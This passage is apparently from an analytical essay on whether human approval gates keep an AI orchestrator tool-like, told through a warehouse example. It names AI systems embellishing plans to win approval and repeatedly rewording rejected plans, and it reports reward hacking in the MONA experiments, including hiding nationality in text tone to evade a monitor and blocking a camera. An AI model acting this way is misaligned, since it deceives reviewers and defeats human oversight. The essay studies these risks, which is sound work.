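One of their theorems bears on the dispute over whether an orchestrator that plans a day at a time is bounded. If a system can influence next week only through the state of things tomorrow, then it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An inspector could therefore find signs of a long-term goal in a single day's plan. But a plan that looks well aimed at tomorrow's stock doesn't show that the system has a long-term goal, because one would expect such a plan from either a harmless one-day planner or a planner with a goal for the decade.

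### Where the boundary runs

Abel and colleagues argue that this dependence on the tester's choices is unavoidable. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each condition holds only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior choices about what counts. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong to the person or to the world the person is exploring.

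The same year of warehouse purchases is consistent with at least three ways of drawing the system's boundary. If the boundary includes only the orchestrator and the services, the manager is part of the environment, like a supplier who sometimes refuses an order, and the system looks like an agent that someone can override. If it includes the manager and treats the software as equipment, like Bohr's stick, the manager is the agent. If it includes everything, the composite is the agent, and the manager's refusals are part of its decision process.

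How well each description fits depends on the manager. The stick comparison suits a manager who refuses plans for their own reasons and thereby changes what is purchased. It doesn't suit one who approves everything, because nobody would say a person was wielding a stick that moved the same way whatever they did. The first description best fits a manager who decides by coin toss, since they are a source of random delay, like bad weather on the delivery route.

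Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and they admit that their argument is philosophical and not yet a formal proof. Their conclusion is easy to overstate, because once a tester has fixed the boundary, the goal and the outcomes to measure, whether the manager's answers affect those outcomes is a matter of fact. They do rule out the possibility that an approval gate makes a system a non-agent under every reasonable description.

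The widest boundary needs some defence because it may seem odd to ascribe a goal to a manager and some software together. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the equivalent claim about companies and states in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. A company can do this through its records, policies and staff. The warehouse composite has stock records and forecasts, a 2% target, and services that place orders. Because the gate sits between the target and the orders, the composite can act only with the manager's help, just as a company can act only with its employees' help. Chai and Railton also allow that a group of agents can be an agent in its own right.

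List and Pettit also argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, so adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that people set the direction. Suppose three managers decide by majority vote, and each would buy from the second supplier only if demand is rising and the usual supplier is unreliable. The first manager believes both things, the second believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that the supplier is unreliable. Two of the three therefore oppose buying. But if the orchestrator has them vote on each belief separately and draws the conclusion itself, both beliefs pass two to one and it places the order. The order then depends on how the orchestrator divided the question, even though every input came from a person.

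A reader of Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, his 2023 post on open agencies, made a broader version of this point. The reader argued that even if every component is well aligned, the whole can drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as corporations made of good people sometimes do, and that the goals of systems with many parts, from corporations to ant colonies, can be notoriously hard to change. The analogies are imperfect, since a company's goals are hard to change partly because its staff have careers and loyalties that software services lack. But they are still a good reason to test whether a composite's goal can be changed rather than assume it from the design.

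### A choice among eight plans

Suppose the company takes Drexler's advice and shows the manager eight plans each morning. By the bit count that a commenter applied to his 2023 post, picking one plan gives at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about the manager's preferences. A two-page plan has about 4,000 characters, and well-compressed English takes very roughly one bit per character, so each plan contains about 4,000 bits. Over 250 working days, the manager provides at most 750 bits towards chosen plans that contain about a million bits in total.

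The orchestrator also decides which plans the manager sees. If it generates 4,096 candidates and shows the eight it scores highest, it has cut the field by a factor of 512, which is nine bits of selection. The manager makes the remaining three bits of selection by choosing one of the eight. Showing sixteen plans would give the manager one more bit and twice as much to read, while a faster orchestrator could consider a million candidates as easily as 4,096.

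Much of a plan is detail that the manager has no reason to care about, such as the order in which a driver visits two depots. The calculation is a problem for human direction only if some of the other 3,997 bits determine things the manager would have wanted to decide. A growing dependence on one supplier could easily be one of those things, because it may be the same in all eight plans.

### Asking ten times

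The manager's power to refuse has a different weakness, which is that the orchestrator can ask again. Suppose the orchestrator drafts a plan that the manager, on reflection, would not want. There is a 10% chance that it slips through on any one day, because the manager is busy or the wording makes it look routine. The manager refuses it, the target stays the same, and the orchestrator returns with a reworded version. If each attempt has the same chance independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is

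$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Seven attempts are enough to make approval more likely than not. A much better reviewer, who lets an unwanted plan through only 1% of the time, has about a 10% chance of approving it within ten attempts and a 92% chance over a year of daily attempts. The orchestrator will make these repeated attempts if it keeps planning from the same target and keeps finding that roughly the same purchase is the best way to meet it, even if it isn't trying to wear the reviewer down.

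The same arithmetic applies to the manager who decides by coin toss. Although the composite has no consistent direction on any single day, if the orchestrator repeats its proposal for ten days, the chance of at least one approval is 99.9%. Random refusals therefore slow the composite down but hardly affect where it ends up.

The 65% figure depends on a weak assumption, that the manager's mistakes are independent. If a mistake depends only on the content of the plan, every rewording gets the same answer, and the chance of approval stays at 10% however often the orchestrator asks. If each refusal makes the manager more alert and halves the chance of a mistake on the next attempt, the chance of approval within ten attempts is only about 19%. But the orchestrator can also use its record of refusals to improve its wording, which would raise the chance. The 65% figure therefore only illustrates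 how persistence can get a plan past a fallible reviewer. An estimate for a real reviewer would require measuring whether repeated proposals become more or less likely to be approved.

### More than yes or no

Both calculations leave out much of what a reviewer can do. In Drexler's open agency, people also set the goals and keep directing the systems, so a manager with that role can do more than choose among proposed plans.

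A manager who can edit the goal can change a lot with a small message. Changing the target from 2% to 4% takes one keystroke, but it alters every plan for the rest of the year and might remove any reason to buy from the second supplier.

It also helps if the manager gives reasons. A refusal with a one-sentence explanation of about 100 characters carries perhaps 100 bits, more than thirty times as much as a choice among eight plans. The explanation can also constrain later plans. If the manager writes that no supplier may provide more than 40% of the seals, and the system checks every later plan against this rule, the orchestrator can't get a plan that breaks it through by rewording the proposal. The 65% figure assumed that each attempt starts afresh, which is no longer true when a rule carries over. The rule works only if the check applies to the quantities in the plan and the orchestrator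 can't reinterpret the rule to suit its target.

Finally, the manager may be able to end the project. This takes only a yes-or-no decision, and the orchestrator cannot reverse it by rewording its plans if it has no way to restart itself. A composite that stops for good when a person decides it should is at least partly tool-like, even if that person had let the orchestrator choose every plan until then.

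This reply is strong when the reviewer has these powers, but many reviewers don't. The spare-parts manager approves plans for meeting a target that someone else set, and probably couldn't shut the system down without asking a director. In that case, people still control the goal, but the reviewer isn't one of them. The reply also concerns what a reviewer could do rather than what the reviewer actually does. A manager who never edits a goal, writes a reason or considers stopping the system supplies no more direction than the two calculations suggest.

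### If the manager thought differently

These theories define an agent differently, but most of them suggest looking at how much outcomes would change if the reviewer's judgement changed. A company could make this comparison without settling the definition.

To use this test, the company picks an outcome that reflects direction, such as the share of seals that come from the largest supplier at the end of a year. It then estimates what that share would have been if the manager had held different views but the target, orchestrator and market had been the same. It could run the orchestrator on past data with several stand-in reviewers, or put two managers with different priorities in charge of two similar depots. Suppose the share is 70% under a manager who cares most about speed and 66% under one who worries about dependence. The shares are close even though the managers' views differ sharply,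 so the composite's direction depends little on either of them. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the direction depends heavily on the manager's judgement.

The comparison has to cover outcomes over many cycles as well as individual approvals and refusals. The worried manager might refuse sixty plans in a year, which would look like very active human control in a log, while the orchestrator still reaches the same supplier through a series of smaller orders.

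The test is also fairer than an approval rate to a manager who agrees with the orchestrator. A manager who reads all 250 plans and approves them because they are good may have a great deal of influence, since they would have refused any they thought were bad. If they approved all 250 without reading them, they would have none, because a change in their views about suppliers would never reach the system.

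If replacing that second manager with an attentive person would substantially change purchases, the gate works but the manager, much like the board in Ngo's comparison, isn't using it. If purchases would barely change, the fault lies in the gate, perhaps because plans reach the reviewer too late or contain no real alternatives. The company would need a different fix for each problem, and an audit that only confirmed that a person had approved every plan would miss both.

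The test still has the problem of frames, because someone has to choose the outcomes. A manager's judgement might strongly affect what the company pays for seals but barely affect who supplies them, so the composite could be tool-like about price but not about suppliers. Reporting several results makes more sense than looking for a single verdict. The idea is close to the tracking condition in work on meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

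A harder problem is that the test takes the manager's judgement as given. An orchestrator that has spent a year recording which explanations this manager accepts may have shaped the manager's idea of a good plan. The composite could then pass the test because outcomes depend heavily on the manager's judgement, even though much of that judgement came from the orchestrator.

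## What happens when a system is built to win approval?

The warehouse orchestrator has its own target and needs the manager's approval only to act on it. A designer could instead replace the 2% target with approval itself, so that the orchestrator proposes whatever plan it expects the manager to rate most highly. That sounds more tool-like, because the manager's views would shape every proposal as well as decide which ones take effect. But the benefit depends on whether the system learns what the manager would endorse on reflection or only what the manager approves when busy.

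### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, in *Approval directed agents* (2014), imagines an AI system called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ is an action and $R_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give it after thinking it over. Arthur predicts these ratings, so Hugh rarely has to work them out himself and can oversee many such systems at once. For the same reason, the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than a real manager could, with help from assistants and powerful computers, and can rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next.

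When playing chess, Arthur makes the move Hugh thinks is best, which may be worse than the move a program with the goal of winning would make. Christiano accepts this disadvantage. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

In return, he expects three advantages over a fixed goal. The first is that designers commit to very little in advance. A system with a badly specified goal may never correct the mistake by itself, but Arthur does what Hugh would approve of even in unforeseen situations, and looks for flaws in its own design if Hugh would want that. Suppose a flood leaves a town's waterworks in urgent need of a pump seal. Under the 2% target, that order counts the same as any other, but a system that predicted the manager's ratings could put it first without anyone rewriting the target.

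Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur should merely behave "lackadaisically", and people should soon notice, unless Hugh deliberately approved actions that concealed the problem. But a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it.

The third advantage is deference to the user. *Abstract approval-direction*, another of Christiano's posts, gives the example of an agent that could learn more about its user by dismantling the user's brain. Even with a crude model of people, the agent can predict that the user would disapprove, so it holds back without needing a separate rule about obedience.

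### Where the overseer falls short

A system that searches for high ratings may find actions that get them for bad reasons. Hugh has blind spots, and the more options Arthur considers, the more likely one is to exploit a blind spot. Christiano replies that the same rule could govern Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur would pursue a line of thought only if Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would not approve of a search for errors in his own judgement. This helps if a step of reasoning is easier to judge than a finished plan, which it often is. But Hugh could also misjudge the steps, and there are far more of them.

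The problem is worse when Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards. Arthur then predicts Hugh's later ratings, which depend partly on what Arthur does now. Someone else might also enter false ratings. Christiano thought this version was promising but wouldn't want to use it when the stakes are high. This version is also the most like the warehouse, where the orchestrator works from a record of past answers.

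A second objection is that Hugh may approve of an action because he can't see where it leads. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano suggests building up the overseer in stages. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then help to oversee the next. Hugh could also consult Arthur while rating one of Arthur's proposals. The method requires each overseer to recognise a real improvement in the next, and an error missed at an early stage could affect every later one. The warehouse manager would learn little by asking the orchestrator whether its own plan is sound, unless the answer came from a copy with no stake in the plan.

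Christiano thought the most important objection was that goals may arise inside the learned system. To predict Hugh well, Arthur might start to pursue goals of its own. Or developers might search through many possible agents, keep those that score best, and end up with one that wins Hugh's approval in tests for some other reason. Christiano compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them reliable maximisers of it. In 2014 he thought that such a search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, and that developers were unlikely to rely on one. Today's language models come from training of broadly this kind. He later came to think that this training probably could produce approval-directed agents, but he was still looking for what might prevent it. The objection stands, since his guess about whether a capable agent could avoid internal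 goals was "it depends on how AI plays out".

Even a well-informed Hugh can give ratings that lead Arthur to take bad risks. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for a disastrous crossing and only a small penalty for too much caution. If the disaster scores −1,000, the expected rating of driving across falls to about −9 and Arthur takes another route. A log of approvals and refusals has the same defect as Hugh's first scheme, because it shows how likely the manager is to approve something but not how much harm a mistaken approval would do.

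### Approval as an objective and as a gate

An approval objective determines which plans a system looks for, while an approval gate determines whether a plan takes effect. A system can have either one without the other. In Christiano's example, Arthur seeks Hugh's approval, but Hugh could spend his time "relaxing on the beach" while Arthur does almost everything without his review. Christiano adds that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur also asks when it is wrong about what Hugh wants. In the warehouse, every plan must pass an approval gate, but the orchestrator's objective is to reduce stock-outs, not to win approval.

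The objective has one clear advantage for human direction. An orchestrator that predicts the manager's ratings can apply the manager's views to every detail of a plan, which a yes-or-no decision can't do. If the manager starts to distrust a supplier and the orchestrator learns of it, the orchestrator drops that supplier from its proposals before the manager reviews them.

The objective of winning approval doesn't guarantee that anyone is there to give it. Without a human review gate, an approval-directed orchestrator could keep buying seals based on its model of a manager who resigned last month. A gate would prevent that, and would also catch any wrong predictions the manager can recognise.

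Many systems will have both a human review gate and an objective concerned with results. Approval is then a means to those results, which gives the system an incentive to persuade reviewers.

### When does advice have to persuade?

Drexler discusses this problem in his 2019 report, where he deals with AI advisers. An adviser can produce results only if its client takes the advice. Developers who optimise the advice for results therefore also optimise it for acceptance, and the adviser can score higher by distorting costs and risks. Drexler's solution is to optimise for the results the advice would have if the client accepted it.

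Suppose the orchestrator has a plan that is worth 10 points to the company if the manager approves it and nothing if the manager rejects it. The manager approves it 50% of the time when the orchestrator describes it plainly and 90% of the time when the orchestrator embellishes.

| Description | Chance of approval | Score for results | Score for results given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
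| Embellished | 90% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |

Embellishment nearly doubles the score under the first objective but doesn't raise it under the second, which leaves out the chance of approval. The second objective doesn't reward plain language either, since both descriptions score the same. If the orchestrator learned to embellish elsewhere in its training, the second objective wouldn't correct that.

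The choice of objective also affects which plans the orchestrator proposes. If the manager would approve a more familiar 7-point plan 95% of the time, an orchestrator optimising for results would propose it instead of the plainly described 10-point plan, because its expected value is 6.65 points rather than 5. The manager would then never see the better plan. Optimising for results given acceptance favours the 10-point plan, but it would also favour an 11-point plan that the manager refuses 99 times out of 100, so an orchestrator that could submit only one plan a day might get very little done. Offering several plans at once, as Drexler recommends, avoids much of this problem.

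The tie in the table assumes that the plan is worth 10 points whenever the manager accepts it. But managers often know things that the orchestrator doesn't. Suppose the second supplier is sometimes short of staff, so the plan is worth 10 points on half of all mornings and nothing on the rest, and the manager can tell which are which. Out of 100 mornings, a plain description gets approval on the 50 good ones, and the accepted plans average 10 points. An embellished description gets approval on those 50 and on 40 bad ones, and the average falls to about 5.6. If a company measures the real results of accepted plans, embellishment can therefore lower the score, because the manager approves bad plans that she would have rejected if they had been described plainly.

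Drexler doesn't expect developers to choose the safer objective on their own. If they compete to increase demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice wins. He compares the outcome to news stories that attract attention and are often false. A company that tried two orchestrators for a month might well buy the one whose plans were approved 90% of the time over the one at 50%, even if the plans were equally good.

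### Rewarding one step at a time

Persuasion can also take several steps. An orchestrator might propose a small, harmless order on Tuesday because it will make a large order on Friday look routine. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, that removes the reward for this kind of preparation.

The method targets reward hacking that needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough by itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts a system so that its choice at step $i$ maximises the reward for that step plus the rewards it can expect later:

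$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Ordinary training would give Tuesday's order credit for Friday's approval, while MONA gives it credit only for how sensible it looks on Tuesday.

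Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded correct tests but did not check whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor code that passed them. It scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests and lower on a separate set of good tests.

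In the second environment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the rewritten text, so the same finances read more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without the information, and the swap didn't affect it.

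In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid them. They attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training began. Hidden reasoning can therefore develop even when training does not penalize open reasoning.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which a simple agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushes in only one. When the researchers applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop.

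These results support MONA's central claim, because the training runs differed only in how they assigned credit. But the environments are small, and the researchers designed them to encourage multi-step hacking. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, far fewer than 250 daily plans.

MONA also fails if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, because that led the copy to better-scoring decisions. An approval gate has an advantage here, because the manager judges Tuesday's plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the company trained its orchestrator on those judgments alone, the method would be close to MONA. Raising or lowering the plans' scores at the end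 of the quarter based on stock-outs would make it close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What short-sighted training costs

The drawback of MONA is that the system can't learn good strategies its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. A warehouse manager might likewise reject an odd-looking arrangement of stock that would have worked very well.

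The loss matters less where the score poorly reflects what people want, as in the programming task, where the MONA model did the actual job better. But Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and proposed MONA for when developers no longer could.

A real overseer is also less reliable than the one in the Camera Dropbox experiment, which computed its approval from a policy already known to behave well. When the researchers added random errors to that approval, the agent could still do the job without hacking, although it had to look further ahead when the approval was very noisy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with simple models that had learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the original data, the agent hacked in 91.5%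 of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath's best learned overseer also prevented all hacking, but the agent did the job in only 11.9% of episodes.

That figure is a poor guide to learned overseers in general, because Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The result does show that zero hacking is weak evidence of good oversight unless the system is also getting its work done.

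Under MONA, a system can still raise its reward by misleading the overseer about the action under review, which matters a great deal for the approval gate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. *Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post about the same method, argues that a single step gives a system fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and limits the damage if it succeeds. For the warehouse, this supports short plans with tight limits, though the orchestrator could still learn to write a very convincing page about today's order.

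MONA also doesn't guarantee that a system won't plan ahead. It removes a reward for doing so, but a model may have learned to plan ahead in other training, and the orchestrator's record of past refusals gives it plenty of information to plan with.

### What a careless reviewer teaches

A company may unintentionally build a system that wins approval by keeping whatever the reviewer accepts. Developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and use it to train the next version of a system. Even without training, an orchestrator may reuse wording from approved plans, or a company may keep the templates that caused the fewest arguments.

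*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this can become a feedback loop. An alert reviewer examines a plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one accepts any fluent explanation. If training counts approval from either as success, the system moves towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder, so the next approvals involve even less judgement. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they measure approval but want well-examined decisions.

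Suppose the orchestrator describes half of its plans plainly and embellishes the other half, though all are equally good. As before, the manager approves 50% of the plain ones and 90% of the embellished ones. After each round, the company retrains the orchestrator on the approved plans, so that each style becomes as common as it was among the approvals. The embellished share rises from 50% to 64% after one round, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. The composite becomes more persuasive with each round, even though no component has the goal of persuading anyone.

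The same process can also reduce embellishment. If the manager is slightly suspicious of embellished plans and approves only 45% of them, their share falls to about 26% after ten rounds. A small, consistent preference is enough, provided that the manager can see the difference. If a plan's description leaves out a risk, the manager can't see it, and the approvals contain no signal against plans that carry that risk.

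This loop is hard to reconcile with Christiano's expectation that an apathetic overseer would produce a lackadaisical system. Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as approval. Christiano's Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long reflection, whereas a training process usually has only the button a real person pressed. A careless Hugh could still have excellent judgement on reflection, so his carelessness wouldn't affect a system that predicted that judgement, but a system trained on his clicks would learn from his careless approvals. Approving summaries that happened to omit problems would be enough to teach it concealment, even if he didn't intend to.

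Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. They support it with research on fatigue and on people's preference for agreeable systems, but they don't measure it in a deployed product. Experiments with language models do offer some direct support for the mechanism, having found that training on human ratings can make errors harder for people to notice. Because people often prefer fluent and confident answers, including ones that make them less sceptical, Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that users could simply give low ratings to anything that weakens their oversight. They want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

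The loop is an awkward case for the claim that review keeps a composite tool-like. The orchestrator's behaviour would depend heavily on the manager, as a tool's should, but it would have learned mostly the manager's lapses. This would also be hard to spot in the company's records. In the ten-round example, the approval rate climbs from 70% to about 90% while the quality of the plans stays the same. The company would see the same rise if the plans had improved. To tell the difference, someone would have to judge the plans without relying on the orchestrator's descriptions.

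## Can people who only supervise still judge what they approve?

The manager has to know the warehouse well to judge a plan without relying on the orchestrator's description of it. Before the company had an orchestrator, whoever made the plans learned the warehouse by making them, but the manager now only reads them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined the same change from doing work to supervising it in pilots and power-plant operators since the 1970s. In many of their experiments, people who supervised a machine understood the situation less well than people who did the work themselves, and coped worse when the machine failed. The evidence from experienced professionals is more mixed.

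### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. They were writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but the scale also fits the spare-parts plan.

| Level | What the computer does | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a decision the person has already made | Makes the plan |
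| 2 | Helps to list the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Lists options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action for the person to take or leave | Acts on it or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Answers at an approval gate |
| 6 | Selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it | Has a timed veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Reads a notice afterwards |
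| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person | Hears what the orchestrator reports |
| 10 | Decides whether to act and whether to tell the person | May hear nothing |

Level 5 is the last level at which the manager is in the loop. At level 6 the manager is on the loop. Google's Jules belongs at this level because it goes ahead when its timer runs out. At level 7 the manager can still cancel an order if the supplier allows it, but can't stop the plan from taking effect. From level 8 the manager is effectively out of the loop. A company could move from level 5 to level 8 through a few small changes to settings, such as "go ahead unless I object by noon" and then "send me a summary", without deciding to remove the manager.

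Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the warehouse, software collects the delivery records, forecasts demand and places the orders, so the manager has a level 5 role in choosing the action and almost no role in the other stages. A manager who walked round the depot every morning before reading the plan would have the same level 5 role but know much more about what they were approving.

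*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) uses another ten-level scale, based on who monitors the system, who generates options, who selects one and who carries it out. In a "rigid system", the computer generates the options and the person selects one, which is close to Drexler's open agency, where people choose among competing plans. Under "supervisory control", two levels higher, the computer also selects, and the person only shares the monitoring. The spare-parts manager is nearer to supervisory control, but has the power to refuse.

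Kaber and Endsley think people are badly suited to following another controller's actions and accepting or rejecting them. They call someone in this job a "passive information processor".

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument for that view is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She starts from the observation that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

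To take over from automation, operators need physical skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state, all of which they get mainly by running the plant. Physical skills fade without use. Knowledge of the process develops when people apply it and find out whether it worked, so classroom teaching doesn't teach it as well. The picture of the current state takes time to build, which is why manual operators might come into the control room up to half an hour before their shift. Yet operators of an automated plant have to step in when conditions are unusual and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves people with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

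Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company that made its manager tick a box beside every line of the plan might have the same problem.

Bainbridge's most serious objection for an approval gate is that the reviewer has "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person can, so the person can't check in real time that each decision is right, only that it looks acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how a human should judge which ones to accept.

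That conclusion is too strong for the warehouse. Recognising a bad plan is often easier than finding the best one, and a manager who could never work out the cheapest way to stock 4,000 parts can still see that a plan buys every seal from one company. The manager may also know that the directors would hate this, which the orchestrator has no record of. Bainbridge's objection does apply fully to whether the plan will bring stock-outs down to 2%. If the manager can't check that forecast, they have to take it on trust.

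Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot corrected for a gradually failing engine. The crew didn't notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it close to the sea. An orchestrator could similarly compensate for a failing supplier by paying a little more each week for seals from elsewhere. Stock-outs would stay under 2%, and the manager might learn of the trouble only when the alternatives ran out.

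The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated systems were relying on the skills these people had gained, which later operators would not have. An approval gate's success under its first manager may therefore be weak evidence that it will work under the third.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Better machines can make some of these ironies worse, because operators get less practice at dealing with failures.

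### Losing the picture

Bainbridge draws on several experiments but doesn't measure how much supervisors lose. Later researchers did so partly by measuring situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defines as noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. The warehouse manager might see that a delivery is late, understand that it leaves the southern depot short, and expect stock-outs by Friday. Endsley describes the out-of-the-loop problem as difficulty keeping track of both the system and the automation that controls it. A manager with this problem might not know how many seals are left, or why the orchestrator has stopped ordering them.

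Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that could recommend or make the decisions. They compared five arrangements, in which people decided alone, received advice, let the system act if they agreed, could veto what the system was about to do, or left every decision to it. The researchers then made the expert system fail, so everyone had to decide unaided.

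People who worked with more automation tended to understand the situation less well and take longer over decisions after the failure. Those with some control did better than those who left everything to the system. The researchers thought awareness was lower most likely because people had moved from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the system's work. This is some of the closest evidence on approval gates, since one of the arrangements was a gate. It suggests that having to agree preserves some understanding but isn't a substitute for making the decision.

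Kaber and Endsley tested all ten of their levels of automation on 30 university students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students earned points for eliminating them in time. During two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked what was happening and what would happen next. Students eliminated the most boxes when they made the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped to generate the strategy.

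*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions, but that their awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options. Perhaps people who didn't have to choose had more time to watch the screen. If so, the warehouse manager could make fewer choices without understanding less, provided they spend the time saved on the warehouse rather than on other work.

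### Taller trees

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. The experiments measured different things in different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one from least to most automated, and again by results. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

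More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after it failed (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

They found the greatest harm where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. In those six, the correlation with normal performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. An orchestrator that drafts the plan belongs to the riskier category, unlike a forecasting service that only predicts demand.

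The −0.90 is tentative, however, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of the same research team. The result agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding, but it can't show that an approval gate is nearly useless once a machine writes the plans.

The pooled experiments also measured how well participants took over a task by hand after a failure, which the warehouse manager rarely has to do. The manager has to notice a bad plan while the orchestrator is still running normally. Lower awareness should make that harder, but the correlation for takeovers doesn't measure how much harder.

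### Crews who know the plant

Most of the participants were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show no clear pattern. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and in one of the military studies more automation was associated with worse performance even while the automation was working.

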